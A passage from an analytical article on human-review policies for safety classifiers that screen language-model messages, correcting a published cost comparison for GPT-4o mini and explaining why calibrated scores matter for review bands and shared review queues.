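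They report that the predictor cut the expected cost for GPT-4o mini by 71% compared with the best simple uncertainty rule, from \$132 to \$38. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, once by leaving out its cost and again by subtracting that cost from the total. The published F1 scores and review counts allow a corrected comparison, with the cost of one error as the unit:

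| Policy | Items reviewed | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Simple uncertainty rule | 331 | 33 | 245 |
| Learned predictor | 148 | 45 | 140 |

The learned predictor still costs much less than the simple rule, but only about 7% less than having no review. It saves money by avoiding unnecessary reviews, but lets slightly more errors through than the rule does. If an error cost 100 times as much as a review, the same decisions would cost about 36 units with the simple rule and 46 with the predictor. An operator with such costs would reset both thresholds, and the predictor might then cost less again because it ranks cases better.

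Reviewers aren't always right. People disagree most about borderline content, which is what a middle band is meant to send them, so review probably helps less than these calculations suggest.

### When calibration still matters

Like the cost rule for thresholds, the rule for when review pays works only with accurate probabilities.

A fixed middle band needs calibrated scores too. Suppose a guard's scores become accurate only after temperature scaling with $T = 3$. A band from 0.35 to 0.65 on its raw scores then covers only messages whose true chance of harm is between 45% and 55%. To escalate every message whose true chance is between 35% and 65%, the operator would need a raw band from about 0.14 to 0.86.

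Calibration also matters when several guards share one review queue. If one is more overconfident than the others, its mistakes will end up near the bottom of the queue, even if it ranks its own verdicts well. The operator can recalibrate each guard before merging the queues, or give each guard a fixed share of the reviewers' time.
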